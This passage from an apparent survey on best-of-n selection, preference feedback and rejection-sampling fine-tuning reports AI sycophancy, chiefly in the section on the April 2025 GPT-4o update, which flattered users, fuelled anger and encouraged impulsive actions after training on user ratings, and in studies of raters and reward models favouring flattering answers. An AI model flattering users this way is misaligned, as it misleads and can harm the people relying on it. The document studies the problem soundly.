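Suppose some users always take the top option, while the rest choose on merit. The first group would have to cast 72% of the votes to produce the 86% figure. If the second group preferred one model 70% of the time, that model's overall win rate would be only 56%. Random ordering prevents the position bias from favouring either model, but detecting a small difference between them would still take about 13 times as many votes as it would if everyone chose on merit.

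Real users were probably less careless than this. They took a median of six seconds to accept the top completion and nine to accept the bottom one, so Chi and colleagues concluded that choosing the top one wasn't automatic. But users may have accepted the top completion whenever it was good enough, in which case a vote for it shows that it was adequate, but not that it was better than the bottom one.

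Speed can distort choices too. Copilot Arena's users were less likely to accept either completion when they had to wait longer. To stop people from favouring whichever model finished first, Copilot Arena and BigCodeArena show the two outputs only when both are ready.

Users can also vote for an answer because of its length or formatting. Arena offers "style control", which adds such features to the Bradley–Terry model to separate their effect from that of the rest of the answer. This changes the ranking but not the votes, so a reward model trained on the votes without a similar correction could still learn to favour long answers. The correction can also be too large, since some answers are longer because they contain more useful information.

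Users sometimes choose between answers they have hardly read. In the forum post *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, a ChatGPT user admits to often skipping both answers or picking one at random when short of time. *Stupid Feature* describes a user's frustration at having to choose between nearly identical answers, or between two wrong ones. These individual complaints don't show how common the problem is, but when a user picks one of two wrong answers, a reward model trained on that choice will still learn to score it higher.

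The people who vote may also differ from those who don't. Copilot Arena recruited its 1,642 users partly through open-source communities, and they cast 11,604 votes while the system served over 4.5 million suggestions, or about one vote for every 390 suggestions. Collecting more votes from the same kind of user would make the results more precise, but wouldn't make them representative of other programmers.

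### When silence is not dislike

Most users never vote on answers, but they do copy them, share them or ask for new ones. This implicit feedback is plentiful and requires no extra effort from the user. However, people can like an answer without copying or sharing it.

Suppose 60% of users like answer A and 30% like answer B. Of the users who like A, 20% copy it, while 50% of those who like B copy it, perhaps because A is advice and B is code. If nobody copies an answer they dislike, 12% of all users copy A and 15% copy B. A reward model that treats copying as approval and everything else as disapproval will score B higher, although twice as many people like A. More data of this kind would make the model more confident in the wrong ranking.

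Dividing each copying rate by the share of satisfied users who copy would give the true satisfaction rates. Twelve per cent divided by 0.2 is 60%, and 15% divided by 0.5 is 30%. But a product's logs show only that 15% of users copied B, which could mean that 30% liked it and half of those copied it, or that 60% liked it and a quarter of those did.

In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) assume that a user copies an answer only when they like it and are also inclined to act. With their method, ImplicitRM, they try to estimate the chance $s$ that the user likes the answer and the chance $a$ that the user is inclined to act at once, training a separate network for each.

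A copied answer counts as liked. An answer that nobody copied might still have been liked, and the probability of that is

$$w = \frac{s(1-a)}{1-sa}.$$

With the true values from the example, a user who didn't copy A still liked it with probability 0.48/0.88, or 55%. For B the figure is 0.15/0.85, or 18%. At each training step, ImplicitRM calculates $w$ from its current estimates and counts the uncopied answer as partly liked and partly disliked:

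$$-w\ln s - (1-w)\ln(1-s).$$

It updates the estimate of $a$ in a similar way, then recalculates $w$ for the next step. Wang and colleagues prove that if the estimated probabilities are correct, this loss equals, on average, the loss from training on users' true preferences.

The theorem gives no method for getting correct probabilities, and data on which answers users copied isn't enough to determine them. The likelihood of the data depends only on the product of $s$ and $a$, so swapping the two networks' estimates would fit the data equally well. A company could deal with this by asking a random sample of users whether they liked the answer, then checking how many of the satisfied users had copied it.

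The researchers tested the method on three preference datasets. They hid the true labels and simulated which of the liked answers users would copy. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true labels that each reward model explained.

| Dataset | Uncopied answers count as disliked | Best of the other corrections | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
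| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Most of the gain came from no longer treating silence as dislike, which several older corrections also avoid. When the simulated users copied nearly every answer they liked, the simple method did almost as well. Wang and colleagues also used the reward models to train Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning. Its score on HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, was 0.93 with ImplicitRM, 0.91 with the best alternative and 0.84 with the uncorrected reward model.

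These experiments simulated copying instead of recording it from real users. The simulated tendency to copy depended on the true preference, so the tests may not have included cases like A and B, where people copy the less popular answer more often. The default network had already been trained as a reward model, which may have helped it recognise good answers, although ImplicitRM also beat the simple method when it started from ordinary language models. People also sometimes copy an answer by mistake, or to show someone what is wrong with it.

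### Reading preferences from mouse and eye movements

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, published in June 2026, Chang, Gomez and colleagues recorded how people behaved while using language models. They recruited 83 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the data from 59 after quality checks. The workers asked the models about topics they wanted to learn about. In some tasks they compared two answers side by side, and in others they saw one at a time. About ten times a second, a program recorded the mouse position and used a webcam to estimate where the worker was looking.

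Some people read steadily to the end, some turned back partway, and some barely read the answer. On average, they paid more attention to the beginning. With long answers, the mouse followed their eyes closely because they had to scroll.

The researchers then tried to predict which of two answers a worker preferred, using 695 comparisons. Reward models given only the text were right about 55% of the time, hardly better than guessing. A model that used mouse and gaze data, along with the lengths of the question and answers, reached 64%. Without the gaze data it reached 63%, and without the mouse data 61%.

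The 64% figure is probably too high, because Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful features using all the comparisons, including those they later used for testing. Without this selection, using every feature, accuracy was 61%. That still suggests that people's behaviour contains information about their preferences that the text doesn't.

To test whether the mouse and gaze data help in training, the team fine-tuned eight small language models on the collected answers. They then trained each model further on a reward model's predicted preferences, making the predicted winner more likely and the loser less likely. GPT-4.1 mini scored the models' answers from 1 to 10. The second step raised the average score by 0.12 points with the text-only reward model and by 0.35 with the version that used mouse data but no gaze data. The version that used both had predicted preferences most accurately,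 but it raised the average by only 0.19.

Training on the workers' actual choices gained just 0.11, but the two kinds of data went through different training methods. The method for predicted preferences took account of how confident each prediction was, and the workers' choices came with no measure of confidence. The difference in gains therefore doesn't show that mouse movements are better evidence than a person's stated preference.

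Such a reward model can score an answer only after someone has looked at it, so it can't pick the best of 64 new candidates for a user who will see only one. Collecting the data also raises privacy concerns. Chang and colleagues had their participants' consent, but they warn that their results could encourage companies to track users without consent.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see a problem and changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

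OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that, together, the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that this had probably amplified the shift.

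For example, suppose flattery lowers an answer's score on the primary signal by one point and raises its score from user ratings by half a point. With equal weights, training still discourages flattery. If the ratings count three times as much as the primary signal, flattery raises the total score by half a point and training encourages it. OpenAI didn't publish its weights or how much each change contributed, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the problem the ratings caused.

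User feedback also failed as a safeguard. Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on a small number of users, and the results looked good. Such tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they will not catch flattery if users like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model anyway.

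OpenAI admitted in a shorter note that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the longer account, it said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and consider blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when tests with users looked good.

Paid annotators can reward flattery too. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that human raters sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a truthful one, and that reward models sometimes scored the sycophantic answer higher. In 2026, Shapira, Benade and Procaccia analysed mathematically how reinforcement learning amplifies such a bias in preference data, and derived a penalty on agreement to counteract it.

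Users may be especially prone to this bias because they are judging answers to their own questions, often about their own ideas. Lambert argued in a post about the GPT-4o episode in the newsletter Interconnects that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer, and he called the question understudied. Having someone else judge the answer might reduce the flattery, but it would also lose some of the value of users' choices, since users know best why they asked.

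Sycophancy also remains more common on personal subjects. In an analysis quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in May 2026, Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people had asked Claude for personal guidance. The classifier found it in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The figures don't show the cause, but on these subjects there is often no outside check on the answer, and a user's approval may depend heavily on whether the answer agrees with them.

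## Training a model on its own selected outputs

Best-of-n generates n candidates for every prompt. A developer can instead select answers once, on a set of training prompts, and train the model to give those answers directly. If this works, one sample from the new model is about as good as the best of several from the old one.

### The basic loop

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning works like this:

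1. Sample several outputs for each training prompt.
2. Score them with a test, a verifier or a reward model.
3. Keep the good ones.
4. Fine-tune the model to make the kept outputs more likely.
5. Repeat with the new model.

On the train question, a program that checks the arithmetic would keep every A and B. About 80% of the kept answers would be A and 20% B, and a model that learned these proportions perfectly would always be right on its first attempt. With a single question, the model would only be memorising, but developers hope that training on thousands of problems also improves answers to new ones.

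Repeating the loop helps because a better model solves some problems on which the previous one produced nothing worth keeping.

### Which outputs to keep

A developer can keep the best output for each prompt, or pool the outputs for all prompts and keep the best overall. Suppose the four answers to the train question score 1.1, 2.1, 1.7 and −0.8, and four answers to an easier question score 2.6, 2.8, 3.0 and 3.4. Keeping the best answer per prompt selects those scoring 2.1 and 3.4, while keeping the best two overall selects those scoring 3.0 and 3.4, which leaves the train question out of the training data.

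Pooling candidates across prompts makes little sense with an ordinary preference reward model, because its scores have no common zero point from one prompt to another. Pooling works better with a verifier that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. A prompt whose candidates are all poor can then be dropped, whereas keeping the best candidate for every prompt would train the model on the least bad of them.

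When outputs are graded pass or fail, developers often keep every correct one, so easy prompts are overrepresented in the training data. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, sampled 192 answers to each of 100 counting problems, about a third of which were hard. Only 595 of the 7,961 answers kept for training came from the hard problems. *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (2026) points out that the standard procedure also doesn't account for whether the model already solves a problem in one attempt, so part of the training budget can go to problems from which the model has little left to learn.

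Keeping only one output per prompt balances the data but makes it less varied. *MusaCoder* (2026), which trains a model to write code for graphics processors, first kept only the best verified program for each prompt. The model began to imitate a few common templates, which would have hurt the later reinforcement learning, so *MusaCoder* kept all the correct programs instead.

Small differences in accuracy between such recipes are hard to interpret because accuracy also varies with the random seed. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), training on all eligible solutions gave 60.1% accuracy on the easier problems with one seed and 55.7% with another.

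### From STaR to DeepSeek-R1

STaR (Zelikman and colleagues, 2022) applied the loop to step-by-step reasoning by training a model on its own solutions that reached the right answer. According to *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025), STaR differed from later versions by generating one answer per problem at temperature 0 and restarting each round of training from the original pretrained model. For difficult problems, it also put the correct answer in the prompt and asked the model for reasoning that led to it.

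RAFT (Dong et al., 2023) draws several outputs per prompt, keeps those with the highest reward and trains the current model further on them. Meta used a similar method for Llama 2 the same year, drawing best-of-n samples during iterative fine-tuning and updating the model on them (Gui et al.). A reward model selected the samples, since most chat replies have no single right answer to check against.

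DeepSeek used selection at two points in training DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company first collected thousands of examples of readable reasoning. It sampled solutions from R1-Zero, an earlier model trained only by reinforcement learning, kept the correct and readable ones, and had another model and human annotators tidy them up. It trained a model on these examples and then applied reinforcement learning.

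Next, DeepSeek sampled several answers per prompt from the resulting model and kept only the correct ones. It used rules to check some answers and its DeepSeek-V3 model to compare others with a reference answer. It also removed reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read. This gave about 600,000 examples, and DeepSeek added about 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other tasks. It then trained the original pretrained model on the combined set and finished with more reinforcement learning. Creating the training examples took 5,000 GPU hours, out of 147,000 for R1-Zero and R1 together.

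This recipe trains one model on selected outputs from another. DeepSeek also trained six smaller models on the same 800,000 examples. An earlier report, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), describes training expert models for areas such as code and mathematics, then training the final model on filtered samples from them.

Several 2026 reports follow the same pattern. *MintAct* (2026) describes an agent that operates phones, computers and websites. Its developers trained a specialist for each area by reinforcement learning, filtered the specialists' attempts with a judge model, and trained a single model on the roughly 90,000 that remained. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) places the method between two stages of reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did, and restarts from a clean pretrained checkpoint. Its developers drew four candidates per prompt and favoured prompts on which the kept solutions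 agreed, because agreement made a lucky guess less likely.

Discarding every failed attempt by a coding agent wastes a lot of useful work. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge each step of the failed attempts. They left the bad steps in the text but didn't train the agent to reproduce them, so it could still learn from the recoveries that followed. Training only on successful attempts raised the share of SWE-bench Verified bugs fixed by 2.4 percentage points, while also using the failed attempts, filtered step by step, raised it by 3.7 points, to 32.2%.

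### Group sampling in reinforcement learning

DeepSeek's reinforcement learning also compared candidates for the same prompt. Its method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), sampled 16 answers to each question and gave answer $i$ the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}.$$

Training makes answers with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. Suppose a group has four answers, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one is correct, it gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. If three are correct, each correct answer gets 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the group has no effect.

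Best-of-n and GRPO both compare several answers to the same prompt, but best-of-n returns one of them to the user, while GRPO uses the whole group to adjust the model's weights. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning adjusts the weights using only the selected answers. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) describes RAFT, a version of this approach, as a form of Reinforce, a basic reinforcement-learning method, with a reward of 1 for the selected answers and 0 for the rest, so the discarded answers have no direct influence on training.

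Xiong and colleagues compared these methods on mathematics, drawing four answers per prompt from the current model in each round. RAFT++ is their version of RAFT, with two corrections from reinforcement learning that account for small changes in the model since it produced the samples. PPO is an older reinforcement-learning method. The table shows average accuracy in percent over three benchmarks.

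| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both models and improved faster at first. But training only on successes quickly made the outputs less varied, and GRPO eventually overtook RAFT++.

Chaudhry found a much larger gap on the counting problems. Starting from Qwen3-4B-Base, GRPO beat rejection-sampling fine-tuning by 8.4 to 10.9 percentage points on three sets of training prompts, even though Chaudhry had tuned only the fine-tuning method's settings. One round of fine-tuning hardly changed the model's accuracy at temperature 0.

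Xiong and colleagues drew new samples throughout training, while Chaudhry's main comparison used a single batch from the original model. Sampling three times instead of once closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap. GRPO drew new samples 300 times and also learned from failures, so Chaudhry's experiment can't show how much of the remaining gap came from each difference. The experiment also covers only one artificial task and one small model.

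### Imitating best-of-n itself

Some methods train a model $\pi$ to reproduce the whole distribution of best-of-n outputs, $\pi_n$. The most direct way is to fine-tune $\pi$ on best-of-n picks, which minimises $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi)$. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this would reproduce $\pi_n$ exactly, but Gui and colleagues found that in practice it improved only slightly on the reference model.

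Their method, BoNBoN, also learns from the worst candidate. Let $y_b$ and $y_w$ be the best and worst of n candidates. BoNBoN adds the following term to the ordinary fine-tuning loss:

$$\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_b \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_b \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - (n-1)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{k}\right]^2.$$

The last part of the bracket is the average amount by which best-of-n shifts the log ratio. Best-of-n multiplies an output's probability by about $nF^{n-1}$, so its log probability changes by ln n + (n − 1) ln F. On average, ln F is −1/n for the best candidate and −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) for the worst. Subtracting the second from the first and multiplying by n − 1 gives the sum in the formula, which is 18.15 for eight candidates. The developer therefore doesn't have to tune a penalty strength.

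Neither part of the loss works well alone. The new term controls only the ratio between two outputs' probabilities, so a model can satisfy it by making both less likely, as long as the worse one falls further. In the experiments, the lost probability tended to go to very long answers. The ordinary fine-tuning loss prevents this by keeping the best candidate likely.

Gui and colleagues tested BoNBoN with eight candidates and a 2.8-billion-parameter model. On dialogue, it reached a win rate of about 85% against the reference model, close to the theoretical rate of 8/9, or 89%, for actual best-of-eight sampling. Other training methods with similar win rates nearly doubled the length of the answers. The same reward model chose the training examples and scored the results, so the test measures how well BoNBoN reproduces that model's choices, not whether people prefer BoNBoN's answers.

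Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, minimise the divergence in the other direction, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_n)$. Ignoring ties and a constant, this is the same as maximising

$$(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln F(y)\right] - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

This is the RLHF objective with ln F as the reward and a penalty strength of 1/(n − 1). The reward is 0 for the best possible output, −0.69 for a median one and −4.6 for one at the 1st percentile, so the objective puts more weight on avoiding bad outputs than on choosing between good ones. The researchers estimated F in advance from about 200 samples per prompt and could then aim for a larger n without drawing more samples.

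The experiments used summaries of Reddit posts, with n = 100 and a separate, larger reward model for evaluation. Actual best-of-100 sampling had the highest win rate and average reward at every sampling temperature. The trained model came closest. It clearly beat ordinary RLHF at low temperatures but had a similar win rate at high ones.

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, minimises a weighted average of the divergences in both directions. The first pushes the model to cover everything best-of-n might return, which can spread its probability too widely. The second makes it concentrate on outputs that best-of-n strongly favours, which can leave too little variety. In a test that trained a model to match best-of-eight on news summaries, equal weights kept both divergences low.

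BOND also avoids sampling large groups. A model that perfectly learned to match the best of two of its own outputs, then did so again, would match the best of four outputs from the original model. Ten such rounds would reach best-of-1,024. The practical version compares the model in training with a slowly moving average of itself. For each prompt, it draws one output from the model in training and two from the averaged model. The single output gets a penalty of ln 16 if it scores below both others, and no penalty otherwise. A median output scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is (ln 16)/4 = ln 2, the same as under the ln F reward.

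On Gemma 7B, BOND achieved a higher reward for a given drift than Reinforce did at any of four penalty strengths. Google used it to train several open models, including Gemma 1.1 and CodeGemma 1.1. Each round of best-of-two doubles n, and the rounds have no natural stopping point. Sessa and colleagues note that aiming for too large an n eventually causes over-optimisation.

### Preparing a model for many attempts

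All these methods train the model to produce a good single sample. If a program will draw several samples, a different kind of training may work better. Suppose each problem can be solved by only one of two approaches, and the model can't tell in advance which. The first works on 60% of problems and the second on the other 40%. A model that always uses the first solves 60% of problems, however many attempts it gets. A model that picks between them at random on each attempt solves 50% with one attempt but 99.6% with eight, if a checker can recognise a correct solution.

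*A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses the term "inference-aware" for training that takes the later selection into account. With an exact checker, the aim would be to maximise pass@n instead of pass@1, which shifts the effort towards hard problems. Raising the success rate on a problem from 1% to 2% lifts pass@16 from 15% to 28%. Going from 50% to 51% adds less than a thousandth of a percentage point, because at least one of the 16 attempts almost always succeeds at either rate.

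*Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) presents imitation and reinforcement-learning methods for training models to perform well under best-of-n sampling. The main difficulty is that picking a maximum is not differentiable, so ordinary gradient methods can't be applied to it directly. The trained models produced a mix of their best answers and more varied ones that might suit a particular prompt better, and best-of-n performance improved.

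### When fine-tuning beats best-of-n

A developer with a limited number of labelled examples could use them to fine-tune the model or to train a reward model for best-of-n. *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn* (Somerstep, Raman and colleagues, 2025; AISTATS 2026) compares the two mathematically for a model that writes strings of ones and zeros. Fine-tuning uses examples of correct responses, while the reward model is trained on the unaltered model's responses, each labelled right or wrong. For best-of-n, the analysis also assumes that every new candidate has at least some minimum chance of being right.

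Fine-tuning can do better than best-of-n when the model can represent the correct rule and every example follows that rule exactly. If only the last token of a response counts, as with the final answer to a sum, the upper bound on error grows with the logarithm of the response length for fine-tuning, but can grow in proportion to the length for best-of-n. Going from 100 tokens to 10,000 then doubles the bound for fine-tuning and can multiply the bound for best-of-n by 100. This large difference disappears if the whole response has to match.

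The result can reverse when either condition fails. If the model can't represent the correct rule, fine-tuning can produce a model that never answers correctly, even though a different setting of the same model would always succeed. One reason is that the model sees correct preceding text at every step of training, but in use it has to continue from its own mistakes. Training also weights every token equally, even if only the last one matters. Best-of-n still has some success in these cases, depending on how accurate its reward model is.

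The other problem arises when the model can represent the rule but the examples don't follow it exactly, for instance because they reach the right answer by a different method. Fine-tuning may then need a number of examples proportional to the response length, while the guarantee for best-of-n doesn't depend on length. This may partly explain why Cobbe and colleagues' verifier overtook fine-tuning as the number of training problems grew.

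Somerstep and colleagues expect fine-tuning to improve relative to best-of-n as models become able to represent more rules, especially for long responses. Their theorems assume the training examples are ideal answers from an outside source, so they don't directly cover a model trained on its own selected outputs. Filtering by final answer probably creates something like the last case, because it keeps correct answers reached in many different ways, including faulty reasoning.

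### Lost variety and lasting mistakes

A developer can replace a faulty selector used at answering time, but training on its choices puts its mistakes into the model's weights. Suppose a reward model gives its highest score to a wrong answer that the original model produces 20% of the time. A model trained to match best-of-four exactly would give that answer 59% of the time. A second such round would raise the figure to 97%, and after a third the model would give a different answer less than once in a million attempts. Even a perfect verifier would then barely help, because the candidates would almost never include a correct answer, and the developer would have to go back to an earlier version of the model.

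DeepSeek saw the reward from its helpfulness model keep rising while performance on programming contests fell. It therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning.

Training can also reduce coverage even when the selector is right, by concentrating the model on a few familiar solutions. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) cites earlier findings that reinforcement learning with checked answers raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k. Chaudhry's results are weak evidence of the same effect. The original model solved 98.0% of 100 test problems within 64 attempts, and the GRPO models solved 95.7–96.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

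Rejection-sampling fine-tuning may preserve more variety than reinforcement learning. In *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026), the reinforcement learning method GRPO did better than two versions of rejection-sampling fine-tuning on hard mathematics problems with one or two attempts, but there was no clear difference with four or more. In *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), which compares the two approaches for recommendation systems, the advantage of rejection-sampling fine-tuning generally grew as the system could make more suggestions, up to 64.

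Training a model to produce varied outputs can also make later selection more accurate. The geometry researchers trained one model specifically for more diverse solutions. With the same verifier, accuracy after selection on the hard problems rose from 53.4% to 56.5%, although a single answer from that model was right only 39% of the time.

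## How far choosing among outputs has become standard

There is good evidence that developers choose among several outputs when training models, offer the method to users as an option, and sell it with more expensive subscriptions. There is no public evidence that they apply it to every ordinary request.

Choosing among outputs during training is routine among developers that publish their methods. Meta, DeepSeek, Google and the makers of several 2026 agents all trained models to produce the kind of output that a selector preferred. Outsiders know less about the leading closed models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), for instance, describes reinforcement learning only in general terms.

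### Parallel answers at a higher price

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a ChatGPT setting called gpt-5-thinking-pro. This was the ordinary reasoning model with "parallel test time compute", meaning that several computations work on one request at once. OpenAI described GPT-5.5 Pro the same way in April 2026.

OpenAI did not explain in either case how the system turns the parallel work into one reply. It might use best-of-n, returning the candidate with the highest score, or it might instead take a vote or have a model read all the candidates and write a new answer.

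In October 2026, OpenAI described GPT-6 Pro as using agents that work on different parts of a task. This division of labour may involve no choosing among outputs, because agents with different jobs don't produce competing answers.

Google's equivalent is Deep Think. *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025) announced it for Google AI Ultra subscribers and attributed its results to "advanced parallel reasoning" that explores several hypotheses at once. The announcement did not explain how the system chooses one of them.

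Google DeepMind released a newer version of Deep Think in February 2026. *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* lists a score of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google built the new mode on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is missing from the table, so the gap reflects both a better underlying model and any gain from parallel reasoning.

The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), an outside test, compares six settings of GPT-5.5 on questions about specialist subjects. The slowest Pro setting scored 63.1%, about four points more than the quickest ordinary setting, and took 6.8 times as long to reply. It scored about 3.3 points more than the heaviest ordinary setting, but their uncertainty ranges overlapped. Running attempts in parallel should not by itself make a reply several times slower, so the Pro setting probably also reasons for longer or spends considerable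 time combining its results.

### Best-of-n as an option in coding tools

Makers of coding tools are more open about what their products do. In June 2025, OpenAI added best-of-n to its Codex agent for subscribers to Plus and more expensive plans, letting users choose among several responses. The announcement, quoted in the forum thread *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*, presented the feature as a way to explore several solutions and "pick the best approach".

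The feature was still there a year later. In June 2026, the command for cloud tasks accepted one to four attempts, according to *Scaling Test-Time Compute for Agentic Coding* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on an independent blog about Codex. An earlier post, *Codex Cloud Exec Best-of-N* (Vaughan, 2026), suggests requesting two attempts at each of several small jobs in the morning, then choosing between them during code review.

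Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI agents, went further towards automatic selection and then partly reversed course. From version 2.2, in December 2025, when a user ran several agents on one task, Cursor waited for all of them to finish, then evaluated the results and recommended a winner with a short explanation. The evaluation examined each solution's logic and explored the project's code to check it, but did not specifically consider style, architecture, length or cost.

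In spring 2026, Cursor 3.0 replaced the editor's selection control with a typed command, /best-of-n. The command gives the same task to several models, each working in a separate copy of the project. A parent agent then comments on the outputs, and the user picks one or asks the agent to merge parts of several. Because the candidates come from different models, there is no single reference model, and the results from earlier sections apply only loosely.

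Many users disliked the change. Most complaints were about the separate copies, which had become slower to set up and harder to track, rather than the comparison itself. Still, some users had relied on the old control, and one wrote that the whole team was disappointed to lose it.

Coder, another toolmaker, offers best-of-n in its product Mux and recommends it when quality matters more than speed, for instance on a bug with several plausible causes. Its documentation distinguishes best-of-n, where every agent gets the same request, from "variants", where each gets a different focus. When the agents finish, a parent agent combines their outputs into one result.

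In all these products, someone has to ask for the extra attempts or pay for a mode that includes them. None of the companies describes drawing several candidates for an ordinary request and returning the best. ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers, but it does so to collect preferences. A company could secretly sample several answers, and users could not easily tell, but this would multiply the cost of generating every reply. That is a strong reason to limit the practice to requests that justify the expense.

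### What repeated attempts gain

Several 2026 tests ran the same coding agent more than once on each task and kept one result. The gains ranged from substantial to none.

*Kozuchi Agent* (2026) reported one of the larger gains. It made eight attempts at each of 500 Python bugs, then chose among the patches partly by running the tests written in one attempt against the patches from the others. The selected patches fixed 376 bugs, or 75.2%, while the best of the eight runs fixed 343. This is a demanding baseline, because a developer could not have known beforehand which run would be best.

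Those 33 extra fixes took 3,500 extra attempts, or about 106 per fix, plus the cross-testing. For another 32 bugs, the candidates included a correct patch, but the selector didn't choose it.

Other gains were smaller. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that choosing among three of its own attempts raised an open model's score by 1.1 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, 2.4 on the harder SWE-bench Pro and 1.9 on a multilingual version. The model compared the attempts in pairs, judging each pair six times.

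Even a small average gain can be useful if it comes from avoiding the worst results. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), agents built predictive models and a simple rule kept the one that did best on a shared evaluation set. With ten attempts instead of one, the median AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) rose by 0.014. The 5th percentile rose by 0.024 and the 95th by only 0.008, so the extra attempts did more to prevent poor results than to improve the best ones.

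In a similar setting, *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found no significant benefit from three parallel runs over one. But the three agents shared a machine and may have slowed each other down.

Choosing among repeated attempts can also work about as well as having an agent improve its own work. *Improving Constraint Models with LLM Agents* (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol to rewrite formal descriptions of scheduling problems and puzzles so that a solver would handle them better. An agent that diagnosed and repaired its own attempts improved results on an average of 102.8 of 150 test cases. Picking the best of five independent attempts improved results on 101, compared with 110 for ten attempts and 106 for twenty. The last two figures are close to the range normally seen across agent runs. A perfect choice among the twenty would have improved 128, so better selection alone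 could have added up to 22 cases.

These tests could all run the candidates in some way. Results are much worse when a language model has to choose by reading alone. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a judge picked one of 16 programs for each problem without running them. It approved of 88% of its picks, compared with 47% when there was only one program, but the share that passed the real tests rose only from 27% to 29%. A judge 4.7 times as large was still badly overconfident.

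### Teams of agents test something else

Much of the 2026 evidence on parallel agents concerns teams, in which a lead agent gives parts of a task to subagents and combines the results. These experiments don't test best-of-n, although people often cite them for or against running more agents. The main difficulty for a team is making the pieces fit into one result, while best-of-n produces several complete results and the main difficulty is telling which is best.

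In *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), Vals AI had models build 50 web applications from written specifications, then used automated browsers to click through each one. The lead agent could run up to five subagents at a time. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), Lyu, Yin and Zhang drew 30 random tasks from each of two benchmarks with hidden tests. In ProgramBench, an agent must rebuild a program from its documentation and a working copy that it can run but not read, and in NL2Repo it must write a Python library from a written specification.

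| Test | Model | One agent | Team | Cost of team (one agent = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web applications | GPT-6 Sol, medium effort | 77.6% | 84.9% | 2.5 |
| Web applications | GPT-6 Sol, maximum effort | 89.0% | 90.4% | 1.8 |
| Web applications | Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort | 91.5% | 91.2% | 2.2 |
| Web applications | Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 89.8% | 93.2% | 5.1 |
| ProgramBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 |
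| ProgramBench | GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | 3.1 |
| ProgramBench | GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | 2.6 |
| NL2Repo | GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | 3.8 |

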